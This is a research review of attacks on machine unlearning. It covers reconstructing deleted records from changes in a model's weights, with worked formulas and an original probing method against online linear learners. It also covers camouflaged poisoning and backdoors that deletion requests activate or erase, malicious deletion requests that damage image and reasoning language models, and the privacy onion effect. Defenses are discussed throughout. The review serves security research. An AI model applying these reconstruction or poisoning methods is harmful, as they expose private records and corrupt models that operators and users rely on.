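In the three-number example, deleting 12 moved the prediction from 6 to 3. Setting $\lambda = 2$ gives $6 + 2 \times 3 = 12$, the deleted value. On the two regression datasets, the best choice of $\lambda$ cut the error by about 70 percent compared with the better of the two models' predictions. A real attacker would have to estimate $\lambda$ from similar data.

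In all the deletion experiments, the main victim is the person whose record the operator deleted, while in Salem and colleagues' work it is the person whose record the operator has just added. An insert-and-delete attacker already knows its own records, so it would have to wait for somebody else's request to learn anything from these methods. Chen and colleagues briefly tested people whose records stayed in the data and found a much weaker leak, with an AUC below 0.6.

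### Planted records as a check on the operator

Users may also have an honest reason to insert a record, delete it and compare the answers: to check whether the operator deleted the record as promised. Sommer and colleagues proposed a method, summarized by Chen and colleagues, in which users plant a backdoor in their data before training. The backdoor is a mark that the model learns to associate with a particular answer. After requesting deletion, users test whether the mark still produces that answer.

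For example, some users might add a small yellow square to their photographs and label them all "ship". If the model learns the association, it will label other pictures "ship" when they contain the square. Suppose it does so for 80 percent of marked pictures while the users' data is in the model, and for 10 percent once the data is gone. After requesting deletion, the users submit 20 marked pictures and accuse the operator of keeping their data if the model labels 10 or more of them "ship". If the answers are independent, they will wrongly accuse an honest operator less than once in 100,000 tests and miss a dishonest one less than once in 1,000.

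The users also need to run the test before the deletion, because a mark that the model never learned will seem to have disappeared. The test checks only the model, so an operator could pass while keeping the photographs on its disks, or fail because it has promised only to leave them out of the next training run.

Auditors and attackers thus need much the same access, and some defenses block both. If an operator stops customers from asking the same questions before and after an update, neither can compare the two models. Gao and colleagues show that differential privacy with strong parameters would prevent all their attacks. It limits how much a few records can change the model's answers, so a handful of marked photographs would barely affect the model, and their owners would have no measurable effect to test for.

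Publishing only the class name hides the small shifts in probability that Chen and colleagues measured. The planted-record test still works because it deliberately makes a large change to the model, and users can see whether the model outputs "ship". This also means the operator can't easily tell a user who plants a mark to check on deletion from one who plants it to make the model misbehave.

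## Recovering exact data from simple models

A linear model multiplies each feature of a record by a weight and adds up the results. It has so few weights that it can't memorize individual records as a large neural network can, so researchers commonly assumed that it posed little privacy risk. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on linear models of income. A strong membership inference attack using 64 shadow models did barely better than guessing. But once the operator deleted one person's record and retrained the model, the researchers could reconstruct that record almost perfectly.

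This simplicity also causes the leak. Least-squares regression, which minimizes the total squared error, normally has exactly one best set of weights. If the operator retrains it without one record, the weights change only because of that record, and a short formula gives the change exactly. In a large network, many different sets of weights can fit the data about equally well, so two training runs may end far apart for reasons unrelated to any record.

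### How one record moves the weights

Let $x$ be the deleted record's list of features and $y$ the number the model tries to predict from them. For the retained records, let $H$ be the sum of $xx^\top$ and $b$ the sum of $xy$. With a single feature, these are the sums of $x^2$ and of $x$ times $y$. The weights without the deleted record are $w^- = H^{-1}b$, and the weights with it are

$$w^+ = (H + xx^\top)^{-1}(b + xy).$$

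The matrix $xx^\top$ has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of $x$. The Sherman-Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change:

$$(H + xx^\top)^{-1} = H^{-1} - \frac{H^{-1}xx^\top H^{-1}}{1 + x^\top H^{-1}x}.$$

Substituting this into the expression for $w^+$ and simplifying gives

$$w^+ - w^- = \frac{y - x^\top w^-}{1 + x^\top H^{-1}x}\,H^{-1}x.$$

The fraction is a single number whose numerator is the residual, the amount by which the retrained model misses $y$. The attacker can therefore multiply the change in the weights by $H$ to get a multiple of $x$. Most linear models have an intercept, which acts as a feature equal to 1 in every record, so the attacker can divide this multiple by its intercept entry to obtain $x$.

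Suppose a clinic predicts bills, in hundreds of dollars, from the number of visits. Five patients made 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 visits and paid 5, 7, 9, 11 and 18. The fitted model is $1 + 3 \times \text{visits}$. When the fifth patient withdraws, it becomes $3 + 2 \times \text{visits}$, so the patient's presence had changed the intercept by −2 and the slope by +1. The four remaining patients made ten visits in all, and the squares of their visits add up to 30. Then

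$$H(w^+ - w^-) = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 10 \\ 10 & 30 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing by 2 gives an intercept entry of 1 and a visit count of 5. The factor of 2 also gives the bill. Since $x^\top H^{-1}x$ is 1.5, the residual is $2 \times (1 + 1.5) = 5$. The new model predicts 13 for five visits, so the patient paid $13 + 5 = 18$.

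This calculation used the exact $H$ of the retained patients, which an outsider doesn't have. Bertran and colleagues estimate it from other people's records drawn from the same population. This works because $H$ depends only on features, and two large samples from one population have similar averages. The samples needn't be the same size, because dividing by the intercept entry removes any overall scale. Errors in the estimate carry over into the answer. If the attacker estimated the sum of squares as 31 instead of 30, they would conclude that the patient had made 5.5 visits.

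### Results on census records and photographs

The attacker in the paper sees the model's weights before and after the deletion. An ordinary customer usually can't see them, but can work out the weights of a linear regression if the service accepts any input and returns unrounded predictions. At the clinic, the prediction for zero visits gives the intercept, and the prediction for one visit gives the intercept plus the slope. Working out the weights of a model with 20 features would take 21 queries.

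The income data came from the 2018 American Community Survey for New York, California and Texas. Bertran and colleagues split each dataset evenly between the operator and the attacker. They deleted the operator's records one at a time, fully retrained the model after each deletion, and measured how similar the reconstruction was to the deleted record. They report near-perfect reconstruction for linear regression, though the attacker had only an estimate of $H$ and ignored the operator's regularization (a penalty that keeps weights small). The models explained only 28 to 31 percent of the variation in income, so even a model that predicts poorly can expose records it was trained on.

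The method also works when the linear model receives transformed features, provided the transformation is public and fixed. The attacker recovers the transformed record, then searches for an input that produces it. This covers the common practice of adapting a large network by freezing every layer except the last.

Classifiers such as logistic regression have no exact formula for the change. For these models, Bertran and colleagues use an approximation:

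$$nH(w^+ - w^-) \approx -\nabla \ell(w^+; x, y).$$

Here $n$ is the number of records and $H$ is the average curvature of the loss, which the attacker again estimates from public data. The right-hand side is minus the gradient of the loss on the deleted record. In a linear classifier, that gradient contains a multiple of $x$. It also reveals the class, because only the correct class's intercept has a negative gradient.

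These reconstructions were less accurate but often still close. On CIFAR-10, the recovered images looked much like the deleted ones, even though the classifier labeled only about half of its test photographs correctly. The attack did less well on support vector machines with transformed census features, where it roughly matched a much simpler method that picks the public record whose prediction changed most.

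The researchers also compared their attack with *Updates-Leak*, the earlier attack on newly added records. Their attack produced images closer to the originals, but they warn that the comparison is uneven because their attacker reads the weights of two fully trained models, whereas the attacker in *Updates-Leak* can only query a model before and after a single training step.

### What is lost in deep networks

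*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker that treats the change in a deep network's parameters as an estimate of the deleted record's gradient. The attacker starts with a dummy image and adjusts its pixels until the image's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the estimate, with a penalty for abrupt differences between neighboring pixels. This requires the parameters from before and after the deletion, but not public data or knowledge of the unlearning method. In the paper, the attacker is a company that hosts the model for its developer.

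The attack worked well against approximate unlearning. The researchers trained image classifiers on public data, fine-tuned them on private data, and removed one private image with a single gradient step. The reconstructions usually showed a recognizable object. This is unsurprising, since unlearning an image by moving the parameters along its gradient reveals that gradient to anyone who can see the model before and after.

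After full retraining, the reconstructions were mostly unrecognizable. Retraining involves random choices, such as the order of the records, that also change the parameters. Some images were recognizable when the private training set contained only 4 to 16 images, but few real services would have a set that small. Extra passes over the data and deleting many images at once both made reconstruction harder, although a few images in one batch of 128 were still recognizable.

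Hu and colleagues also tested an ordinary user who can only query the model. This user can't recover an image but can often infer which class the operator deleted. Before the deletion, the user creates ten inputs per class that the model classifies with near certainty, then checks afterwards which class's confidence scores fell the most. In the test, each class had about 50 private images.

| Share of the class deleted | Correct class, approximate unlearning | Correct class, full retraining |
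|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 50 percent | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

One of the paper's results suggests that a defense need not reduce accuracy too much, although the paper concludes that defenses do. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on 100 further images, at a suitable learning rate, blurred the reconstructions enough to meet the researchers' threshold for safety and raised accuracy by 17 percent. An online learner does something similar whenever it trains on new records, so its normal updates may hide some deletions if the attacker can't see the model immediately after unlearning.

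### Newer attacks on images and text

Later tests confirmed that access to the second model makes reconstruction much more accurate. In *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025), the attack by Hu and colleagues reconstructed CIFAR-10 images with a mean squared error of 0.062, compared with 0.265 for an attack that used only the original model. On chest X-rays, the errors were 0.064 and 0.208.

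Many approximate unlearning methods also train on retained records to keep the model accurate, so the change in parameters mixes the gradients of deleted and retained records. In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) found that inverting this change directly reconstructs deleted records poorly. Their attack collects gradients from the model before and after unlearning, using a small sample of similar data. It improves the reconstructions by discarding the directions that remain prominent after unlearning, which mostly reflect retained records, and keeping those that were prominent only before.

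Maheri and colleagues also propose a defense that changes the parameters without changing the predictions. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights entering a unit and halving those leaving it keeps the output the same. An attacker who subtracts the old parameters from the new ones sees these changes mixed with the effect of the deletion. The defense reduced the advantage of membership inference by up to 92 percent for attackers who could see the parameters and by up to 64 percent for those who could only query the model.

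Researchers have also extended the comparison to language models. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) compares a model's next-word predictions before and after exact unlearning, and exaggerates the difference to steer the generated text toward what the operator removed. *TRACE* (2026) points out that an earlier attack on language models needed the opening words of the deleted text, and offers a method that doesn't.

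A language model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for every token. Approximate unlearning changes the embeddings of the tokens in the deleted text, so the attacker in *TRACE* begins with a list of tokens whose embeddings changed. The attacker then builds sentences one token at a time, keeping those that are likely under the old model and much less likely under the new one. On a standard unlearning benchmark, the attack fully recovered 93 to 96 percent of the deleted samples from a model with 13 billion parameters, depending on the unlearning method, and 65 to 71 percent from a model with 3 billion.

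The attacker needs the complete parameters of both versions. *TRACE* argues that operators often keep old versions for audits and rollback, so the likely attacker is an insider or someone who has broken into the archive. If the model had trained on other people's text between the two versions, the embeddings of many unrelated tokens would probably have changed too, and the list would be less useful.

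*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sees the final model but not the old one. The attacker tries to identify a whole class that the operator has removed, such as every picture of one person in a face recognition system. An attacker who can read the parameters and has a few training samples trains small comparison models and checks which classes the final model's last layer resembles. An attacker who can only send queries evolves an artificial input for each class by trial and error and looks for a class to which the model responds abnormally. The attacks often succeeded in tests on four image datasets and five unlearning methods, but they identify only the removed class, not individual records.

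That limit is hard to avoid when unlearning is perfect, because the final model contains nothing specific to the deleted person. A missing class is easier to detect because its absence is a property of the retained data.

### A known record reveals everyone else's totals

Bertran and colleagues start with an estimate of $H$ and solve for an unknown record. An insert-and-delete attacker instead knows its own record exactly and can use the change in the weights to solve for $H$ and $b$, the totals of everyone else's data. The one-feature version below was worked out for this report, not taken from a published paper.

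In a simple example, an online learner has one feature and no intercept, and it recomputes its least-squares weight after every insertion and deletion. The weight equals the model's prediction for $x = 1$, so any customer can learn it by requesting that prediction. The other users' records give $H = 10$ and $b = 5$, so the weight is $w = b/H = 5/10 = 0.5$, which is all the attacker sees.

It inserts a record with $x = 1$ and $y = 2.7$. The new weight is $(5 + 2.7)/(10 + 1) = 0.7$. Let $v$ be the change in the weight, here 0.2, and $r$ the attacker's residual at the old weight, here $2.7 - 0.5 = 2.2$. Writing $s$ for $x^2/H$, the rank-one formula becomes $xv = rs/(1+s)$. The attacker rearranges it:

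$$s = \frac{xv}{r - xv} = \frac{0.2}{2.2 - 0.2} = 0.1, \qquad H = \frac{x^2}{s} = 10, \qquad b = Hw = 5.$$

The attacker has learned both totals from one record. If the data had included only one other person, these totals would already reveal that person's record, except for its sign.

The attacker deletes its record, which returns the weight to 0.5, and waits. Another user then adds a record with $x = 2$ and $y = 3$. The attacker sees the weight move to 0.7857 and repeats the same probe.

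| | Weight before the probe | Weight after the probe | $H$ recovered | $b$ recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stranger joins | 0.5000 | 0.7000 | 10 | 5 |
| After the stranger joins | 0.7857 | 0.9133 | 14 | 11 |
| **Difference** | | | **4** | **6** |

The stranger's $x^2$ is 4 and the product $xy$ is 6, so the record is either (2, 3) or (−2, −3). The attacker can't tell which from the weights, because both records have the same effect on the model. If the feature can't be negative, as with age or number of visits, the record must be (2, 3). An intercept would also let the attacker tell them apart, because $H$ would then include the plain sum of the feature, which the stranger either raises or lowers by 2.

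Deletion is convenient here but not essential. The attacker could leave its first record in place and subtract its known contribution later.

In a model with an intercept and other features, the attacker may be able to skip the second round of probes. Once it knows $H$ exactly, it can apply the clinic calculation to the weights from before and after the stranger joins. The first round of probes replaces the public data that Bertran and colleagues needed.

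*Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (Quan and Montana, 2026) describes an attack of this kind for models with many features. In the paper's setting, participants keep their raw data and send summaries to a server, which maintains the equivalents of $H$ and $b$ and returns the full linear classifier after every change. A malicious participant submits known changes to recover both totals, then recovers them again after someone else deletes data. The difference between the two sets of totals is the deleted contribution, which the participant can resubmit to undo the deletion.

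The attacker can provably identify the totals only if the responses vary in as many independent directions as there are features. The image model tested had 512 features and ten classes, and each response supplied at most ten directions, so the attacker needed at least 52 responses. In tests with randomly chosen probes, the attack always failed with 51 responses and always succeeded with 52. With specially designed probes, it recovered the correct class for all 200 deleted images, along with nearly exact copies of their features. These features are the output of a fixed network, so an attacker would still have to convert them back into pictures.

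### What breaks the attack

Rounding is a serious obstacle, especially with large datasets. If the service in the one-feature example rounds its weights to two decimals, the attacker estimates the stranger's record as about (2.2, 3.1), which is still close to (2, 3). But if the other users' $H$ is 10,000, the same probe moves the weight by only about 0.0002. Even if the service rounds to six decimals, the error in the recovered $H$ can then reach about 45, while the stranger's record adds only 4 to $H$. For a small probe, this error grows with the square of $H$, so ten times as much data makes it about a hundred times larger.

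An extreme record can restore the signal. With $x = 100$ and a residual of 1,000, the error would fall to about 0.004. An operator can prevent this by limiting the values it accepts. Quan and Montana found that their designed probes were about 300,000 times larger than nearly all honest updates, which makes them easy to detect. Batches made from the attacker's own images mostly looked normal, and with 104 responses before the deletion and 104 after, they still revealed the class of all 1,000 deleted images. But these batches repeated images already in the system, so a check for duplicates would have blocked them.

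Those results used numbers with about 16 significant digits. When the server returned about seven digits, the attack with normal-looking batches identified only 10 percent of deleted MNIST digits, no better than guessing, and 37 percent of CIFAR-10 images. The rounding didn't change any of the 10,000 test predictions on either dataset. Rounding was much less effective against the oversized probes, which still identified 92 of 100 digits and all 100 photographs, so an operator would need to combine it with a size limit. Random noise has much the same effect as rounding, unless the attacker can average it out by repeating probes.

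Regularization of unknown strength $\lambda$ changes the weight to $b/(H + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 2$, the attacker would recover 12 instead of 10 and couldn't tell how much of the 12 came from people's data. But a fixed $\lambda$ does little to protect the stranger, because the second probe would give 16 and the difference would still be 4. If the operator raised $\lambda$ to 3 between probes, the difference would be 5, and the attacker would reconstruct the record as about (2.2, 2.7).

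The attack also fails to isolate a record if several strangers' records are added between rounds of probes. If one stranger adds (2, 3) and another adds (1, 1), the totals rise by 5 and 7, which the attacker could mistake for a single record of about (2.2, 3.1). With several features, the attacker could usually detect the error, because one record changes $H$ by a rank-one matrix and two different records usually don't, but it would still know only their combined contribution. Changes during a round of probes are worse, since the attacker would attribute their effects to its own records. On a busy service, there may be no gap between other users' updates long enough for 52 responses.

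In nonlinear models such as deep networks, the curvature of the loss depends on the current parameters, so there is no fixed $H$ to recover. The rank-one formula therefore holds only approximately and may fail after a large update.

A linear model can resist the probe if it learns by online gradient descent, because its update step doesn't use totals from other people's data. The attacker's own record then reveals nothing about those people beyond what the current weights already show. But another person's record may be easier to expose. With squared error, one step on that record moves the weights by a multiple of its feature vector $x$. An attacker who sees the weights immediately before and after the step can divide the change by its intercept entry to recover $x$, without knowing $H$. If the operator averages 1,000 records into each step, the same calculation gives only a weighted average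 of their features.

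## Deletion requests that change what the model does (2018 to 2026)

An attacker who wants to change a model usually starts with data poisoning, submitting records that make the model behave badly after it trains on them. Most early poisoning research assumed a fixed dataset, in which the order of the records hardly matters. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied attacks on models that receive their training records in a stream.

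### Poisoning a model as it learns

Wang and Chaudhuri trained linear classifiers by online gradient descent on streams of 400 records, for tasks such as telling a handwritten 1 from a 7. The attacker could alter a limited number of records and had to keep their values within a fixed range.

The best records to alter depended on the learner's step size. If the step size stayed constant or shrank slowly, and the attacker cared only about the final model, the best targets were near the end of the stream, where few later updates could undo the change. If it shrank in proportion to $1/t$, the best targets were at the start, because the hundredth record then moves the model only a hundredth as far as the first for the same gradient. These learners were the most vulnerable, since a few early records largely determine the model. The results describe a worst case, because the attacker knew the whole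 stream in advance.

An operator who watches accuracy may notice a gradual decline and stop training. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack that avoids this by preparing the model for a sudden failure. Let $g_{\text{test}}$ be the gradient of the loss on ordinary test data and $g_{\text{new}}$ the gradient on the next batch of records. One update with step size $\beta$ changes the test loss by about

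$$-\beta\, g_{\text{test}}^\top g_{\text{new}}.$$

Normally the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, so their dot product is positive and the loss falls. The attacker submits slightly altered records over many updates. These barely affect accuracy, but they move the parameters to a point where the dot product is negative for a particular later batch. Training on that batch then damages the model, even if every record in it is clean.

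In the paper's best-known result, a simulation of federated learning, a single update cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82 to 28 percent after 1,000 preparatory updates. Participants in federated learning send the server changes to the model instead of records, so the attacker can tamper with those changes directly. In the simulation of online learning, where the attacker could only alter images, the final update lowered accuracy by about 3 to 12 percentage points, compared with 1 to 3 points for a poisoned batch without preparation. The attacker could see the model's parameters throughout. Accuracy fell by about 12 points only when the attacker altered at least 60 percent of the images in each preparatory batch, and by 2 to 6 points when it altered one image in ten.

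### Why a stream leaves little time for inspection

The operator of a fixed dataset can spend weeks searching it for suspicious records before training, but there is no time for this when a recommender turns user logs into a new model within half an hour. According to Pang and colleagues, services that must update quickly may rely on lightweight checks, such as monitoring accuracy, which detect a problem only after the damaging update. Limiting the size of each update helps but slows learning, and a prepared attack can do its damage with smaller updates than an ordinary attack.

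Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, point out that the operator also has no clean original to compare with an altered image. Their method runs each new record through the current model and an older saved version. Because the attacker has tuned its records to the current model, the two versions' outputs differ more on those records than on clean ones, and the difference grows with the age of the saved version.

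This requires the operator to keep old models, which still reflect records that users have since deleted. It may also miss attackers who design their records offline on a stand-in model, as in the deletion experiments below.

### Harmful records that a deletion releases

*Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) credits Di and colleagues with showing in 2022, in *Hidden Poison*, that carefully designed deletion requests can set off a poisoning attack. In this method, known as camouflaged poisoning, the attacker submits harmful records together with others that cancel their effect, then has the cancelling records deleted.

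For example, suppose an attacker submits ten photographs that contain the yellow square from the earlier deletion test and are labeled "ship", along with thirty that contain the square but are labeled correctly. Only a quarter of the photographs with the square are labeled "ship", so the model is unlikely to connect the two. After the attacker deletes the thirty correctly labeled photographs, every remaining photograph with the square is labeled "ship", and the model can learn the backdoor.

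Perfect retraining doesn't prevent this, because the attacker wants a model trained only on the remaining records. If the attacker had submitted the ten harmful photographs alone, the backdoor would have been active from the start, when the operator was most likely to test for it. With camouflage, the model passes those tests, and no suspicious record arrives when the attack begins.

A reviewer can still easily spot mislabeled photographs. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attacks of this type generally relied on wrong labels, and presents a version in which every image is labeled correctly. Some images build a hidden association between a faint pattern, called the trigger, and the attacker's chosen class. Others suppress that association until the attacker deletes them. The attacker designs both sets by simulating training and deletion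 on its own model.

The researchers poisoned 1 percent of the training images, used another 3 percent as camouflage, and then deleted 250 of the camouflage images. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. The success rate is the share of triggered images that the model wrongly assigns to the attacker's class.

| Unlearning method | Success before deletion | Success after deletion | Normal accuracy before | Normal accuracy after |
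|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharded retraining | 8.9% | 89.0% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| PUMA (approximate) | 13.7% | 87.0% | 93.4% | 80.8% |
| First-Order (approximate) | 12.7% | 87.9% | 93.4% | 83.2% |

Under the two approximate methods, normal accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points, which an operator would notice. But the paper reports that deleting the same number of ordinary images did similar harm, so the drop would not identify the attacker. It also suggests that these methods were too crude for a commercial service at the settings used, since 250 images are only half a percent of the dataset.

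The result for sharded retraining is more worrying because accuracy hardly changed, but it is hard to reconcile with another test in the paper. A model trained with two camouflage images for each poisoned one, and no deletions, responded to the trigger only 22 percent of the time. If the percentages refer to all 50,000 training images, deleting 250 of the 1,500 camouflage images leaves two and a half for each poisoned one. Retraining on that mixture should leave the backdoor mostly inactive. Splitting the data into two shards might explain some of the difference, but the 89 percent figure needs replication. An attacker who deleted all the camouflage images would have a better chance against full retraining.

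### Deleting clean images to activate a backdoor

The deleted records need not contain the trigger. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) add a faint trigger to correctly labeled images from the target class and from other classes. The backdoor stays weak because the trigger appears with conflicting labels. The attacker then requests the deletion of clean images from the other classes. Unlearning them weakens the model's association between the trigger and those classes, but its association with the target class remains.

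On CIFAR-10, the trigger already worked on 28 percent of images before the deletion. Afterward it worked on 78 to 93 percent, depending on which of five approximate methods the operator used. The methods also removed much more than the influence of the deleted images. Accuracy on those images fell from 79 percent to between 0 and 18 percent, whereas a model retrained without them would normally still recognize most of them if it had similar images to learn from. The paper includes no test of retraining without the deleted images, so its results may depend on this excessive forgetting.

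Zhao and colleagues object that the attack deletes clean counterparts of the poisoned images, even though the attacker may not have submitted those clean images. When they limited deletions to images used in training, and to the number deleted in their own attack, the success rate after deletion was between 39 and 77 percent. An operator that matched requests to its records would have weakened the attack considerably, but not stopped it entirely.

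### Removing a backdoor after using it

An attacker may also want to remove a backdoor before an investigator finds it. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, designed triggers that work well at first but stop working after the attacker deletes a small share of the poisoned images. They poisoned 5 percent of CIFAR-10 with correctly labeled images and later deleted 250 of them. The attack's success rate fell from about 98 percent to between 0.1 and 25 percent, depending on which unlearning method was used and which one the attacker had prepared for. The method that removed the backdoor most thoroughly also reduced normal accuracy from 94 to 83 percent, which could prompt an investigation.

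This attack probably depends on approximate unlearning. The attacker poisons 2,500 images, or 5 percent of the dataset, and deletes 250 of them, which leaves about 4.5 percent of the data poisoned. In a separate test with 3 percent poisoned, the backdoor worked 90 percent of the time. A model retrained on the remaining images would probably still have the backdoor, and the attacker would have to delete far more images to remove it. Better unlearning would make this attack harder, but camouflaged poisoning would still work.

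The attacker can't erase everything. A saved copy of the old model would still respond to the trigger, and an investigator who found that copy could compare it with the new model.

### Requests that damage the service

Some attackers may only want to make a service worse or more expensive to run. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant et al.) describes planted records that increase the computation needed for unlearning. Even ordinary records can take a lot of computation to remove. If an attacker's ten records fall at random into the five shards of a sharded system, they affect between four and five shards on average. To delete all ten, the operator must then retrain most of the model, and if a record is near the beginning of a shard, the operator must repeat almost all of that shard's training.

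Huang and colleagues attacked accuracy instead, by requesting the deletion of images that the model had never trained on. The attack exploits gradient ascent, a common method of approximate unlearning. It changes the parameters to increase the loss on the supplied records, which is meant to reverse what the model learned from them. If the operator applies it to an image crafted for the attack, it can also increase the loss on everything else.

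The crafted images looked almost the same as real training images. An attacker with access to the model's parameters needed ten crafted images to lower test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 80 percentage points. The most damaging attacks left accuracy at 3.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 percent on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The attacker could also damage one chosen class while keeping the drop in accuracy on other classes below 10 points.

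On CIFAR-10, an attacker without access to the parameters did less well, lowering test accuracy by an average of 36 points with ten images. The paper's abstract reports a much larger effect than its table of results. The attacker refines the images by trial and error, and each trial requires knowing the model's loss after a run of unlearning. A real customer could hardly order that many runs unnoticed. In a more practical attack, the attacker could design the images on its own model and then send them to the target. Ten such images lowered accuracy on the retained data by an average of 48 points, though sets of 100 lowered it by less than 4.

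Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, extend malicious deletion requests to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The attacker looks for training examples whose removal will make the model give a wrong answer supported by plausible reasoning. The attack counts as successful only if the reasoning and the answer agree, because a reader would easily notice a mismatch. The experiments used approximate unlearning, models with up to 8 billion parameters, and 20 target examples. The researchers report that adding a short adversarial string to each record in the request generally works better than choosing among real records.

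### Checking that a deleted record was really submitted

An operator can try to block false deletion requests by comparing each one with its training data. If it can't store every image, it can keep a short numerical fingerprint of each and reject requests whose fingerprints are too far from all of them. But it also has to accept honest copies that have changed slightly, such as a photograph that the user's software has compressed again. Huang and colleagues kept their malicious changes small enough to resemble such changes. Most of the checks performed worse than chance, because the malicious images were closer to the originals than the honest copies were. Comparing pixels directly with stored images also failed.

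A better procedure is to use the submitted image only to find the closest match in storage and then unlearn the stored image, so that the attacker's altered pixels never reach the unlearning algorithm. Many services could avoid the problem more simply by letting users select a conversation or account to delete instead of submitting a copy of the record. Either procedure would also block the altered records in the attack on language models.

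Neither stops camouflaged poisoning, because the attacker did submit the camouflage, the model did train on it, and the attacker has the same right as anyone else to withdraw it. An operator could respond to each deletion request by removing everything that account had submitted, including the harmful records. The attacker could get around this by submitting them and the camouflage from different accounts.

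Even a request to delete unaltered training records can do harm if the attacker chooses them well. Huang and colleagues tried 3,000 random sets of training images for each request size. Under gradient ascent, the most damaging set of ten images raised the error on retained data to 30.9 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for a normal set. Checking that requests match stored data can't prevent this either, so the operator also needs to test the updated model before releasing it.

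### From fixed image datasets to live streams

None of these experiments tested deletion from a model that is still learning. Wang and Chaudhuri, and Pang and colleagues, studied streams without deletion, and the later papers trained a model on a fixed dataset before unlearning part of it. The difference between these setups and a continuously learning model matters most for camouflaged poisoning, where the attacker must keep two opposing effects balanced until it requests deletion.

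In an online learner, the effects of both the harmful records and the camouflage may fade as new records arrive. If the harmful records' effect fades first, deleting the camouflage won't activate the backdoor. If the camouflage's effect fades first, the backdoor becomes active before the deletion, and the operator may find it. The attacker could test the live model after each update and submit more records to restore the balance, which isn't possible with a model that trains only once. But each correction increases the number of records the attack needs.

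The harmful images and camouflage in Zhao and colleagues' main experiment made up 4 percent of the training data. For a service like Cursor's Tab, which handles 400 million requests a day, 4 percent would be 16 million requests a day. A small service, or a model that learns separately for each company, would be a more realistic target. The attackers in these experiments also had a good stand-in for the target model, which is easier to build for a standard image classifier than for a commercial language model.

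The attacker may also have an advantage when the training signal is a user's reaction. A reviewer can see that a photograph of a dog is mislabeled as a ship but can't easily tell whether a programmer was right to reject a suggested edit. The attacker may therefore not need the elaborate methods that keep labels correct in attacks on image models.

The operator's deletion policy also affects when the backdoor activates. If the operator only excludes deleted records from future updates, the camouflage keeps its earlier influence on the live model, so the request doesn't immediately activate the backdoor. If the operator later retrains from scratch, its stored records will include the harmful ones but not the camouflage. The backdoor could then appear months after the request, even though the operator retrained correctly on the data it was allowed to keep.

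## Experiments on people whose records stay in the model (2022 to 2026)

Most attacks on unlearned models try to expose the person whose record the operator deleted. Chen and colleagues briefly tested for leaks about people whose records stayed in the data and found only a weak one. Later experiments studied these people more closely, mainly by testing whether an attacker could tell that their records were in the training data.

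### Removing the most exposed records exposes others

Some records are much easier to detect than others, so an operator might try to protect everyone by removing the easiest ones and retraining. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) tested this on image classifiers.

The researchers used the Likelihood Ratio Attack, a strong form of membership inference that treats each record separately. The attacker trains shadow models, some with the record and some without it, and measures the gap between each model's scores for its top two classes on that record. The attacker then fits a bell curve to the gaps from each group and checks which curve better matches the target model's gap. The researchers ran the attack against 200,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, to find how often it succeeded on each image.

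The researchers then removed the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new models on the other 45,000, and attacked again. They set the attack to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 images that a model had not trained on. Before the removal, the attack had identified 1.5 percent of the images a model had trained on. Most of those were among the 5,000 most exposed, and the rate for the other 45,000 was only 0.1 percent. After the removal, the rate for those 45,000 rose to 0.6 percent, although the images themselves had not changed.

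Carlini and colleagues call this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed records exposes the next. Their experiments suggest that ordinary records become outliers when the operator removes more extreme ones. For example, if a dataset has three photographs of ships in fog and the operator removes two, the model may have to memorize the third because it is now the only one of its kind.

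The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Measurement error was tiny, since two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. The effect persisted after they removed duplicate images. It also persisted when they replaced the 5,000 exposed images with 5,000 randomly labeled ones from another dataset, so the model wasn't simply using freed capacity to memorize more of the remaining images.

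When the researchers removed 5,000 images at random, the attack succeeded about as often as before, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause either. Ordinary deletions may therefore do little harm to the people who stay, if the people who leave are a representative sample. They may not be, because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, users who learn that their records are highly exposed may be the most likely to request deletion. A privacy audit that finds a low risk for someone can also go out of date when other people leave.

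The onion effect is of limited use to an insert-and-delete attacker, because the attacker can delete only its own records. Deleting them all leaves the dataset as it would have been if the attacker had never joined, so a perfectly retrained model exposes other people no more than it would have anyway. The attacker could first plant records resembling a target's, which might make the target harder to detect, but deleting them would only return the target to its earlier level of risk. To learn anything extra, the attacker has to compare the model with an earlier version.

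### Using two models to detect a retained record

Xue and colleagues tested their dual-view attack, in which the attacker asks the operator to delete some records, then compares the models from before and after the deletion to decide whether somebody else's record is still in the data.

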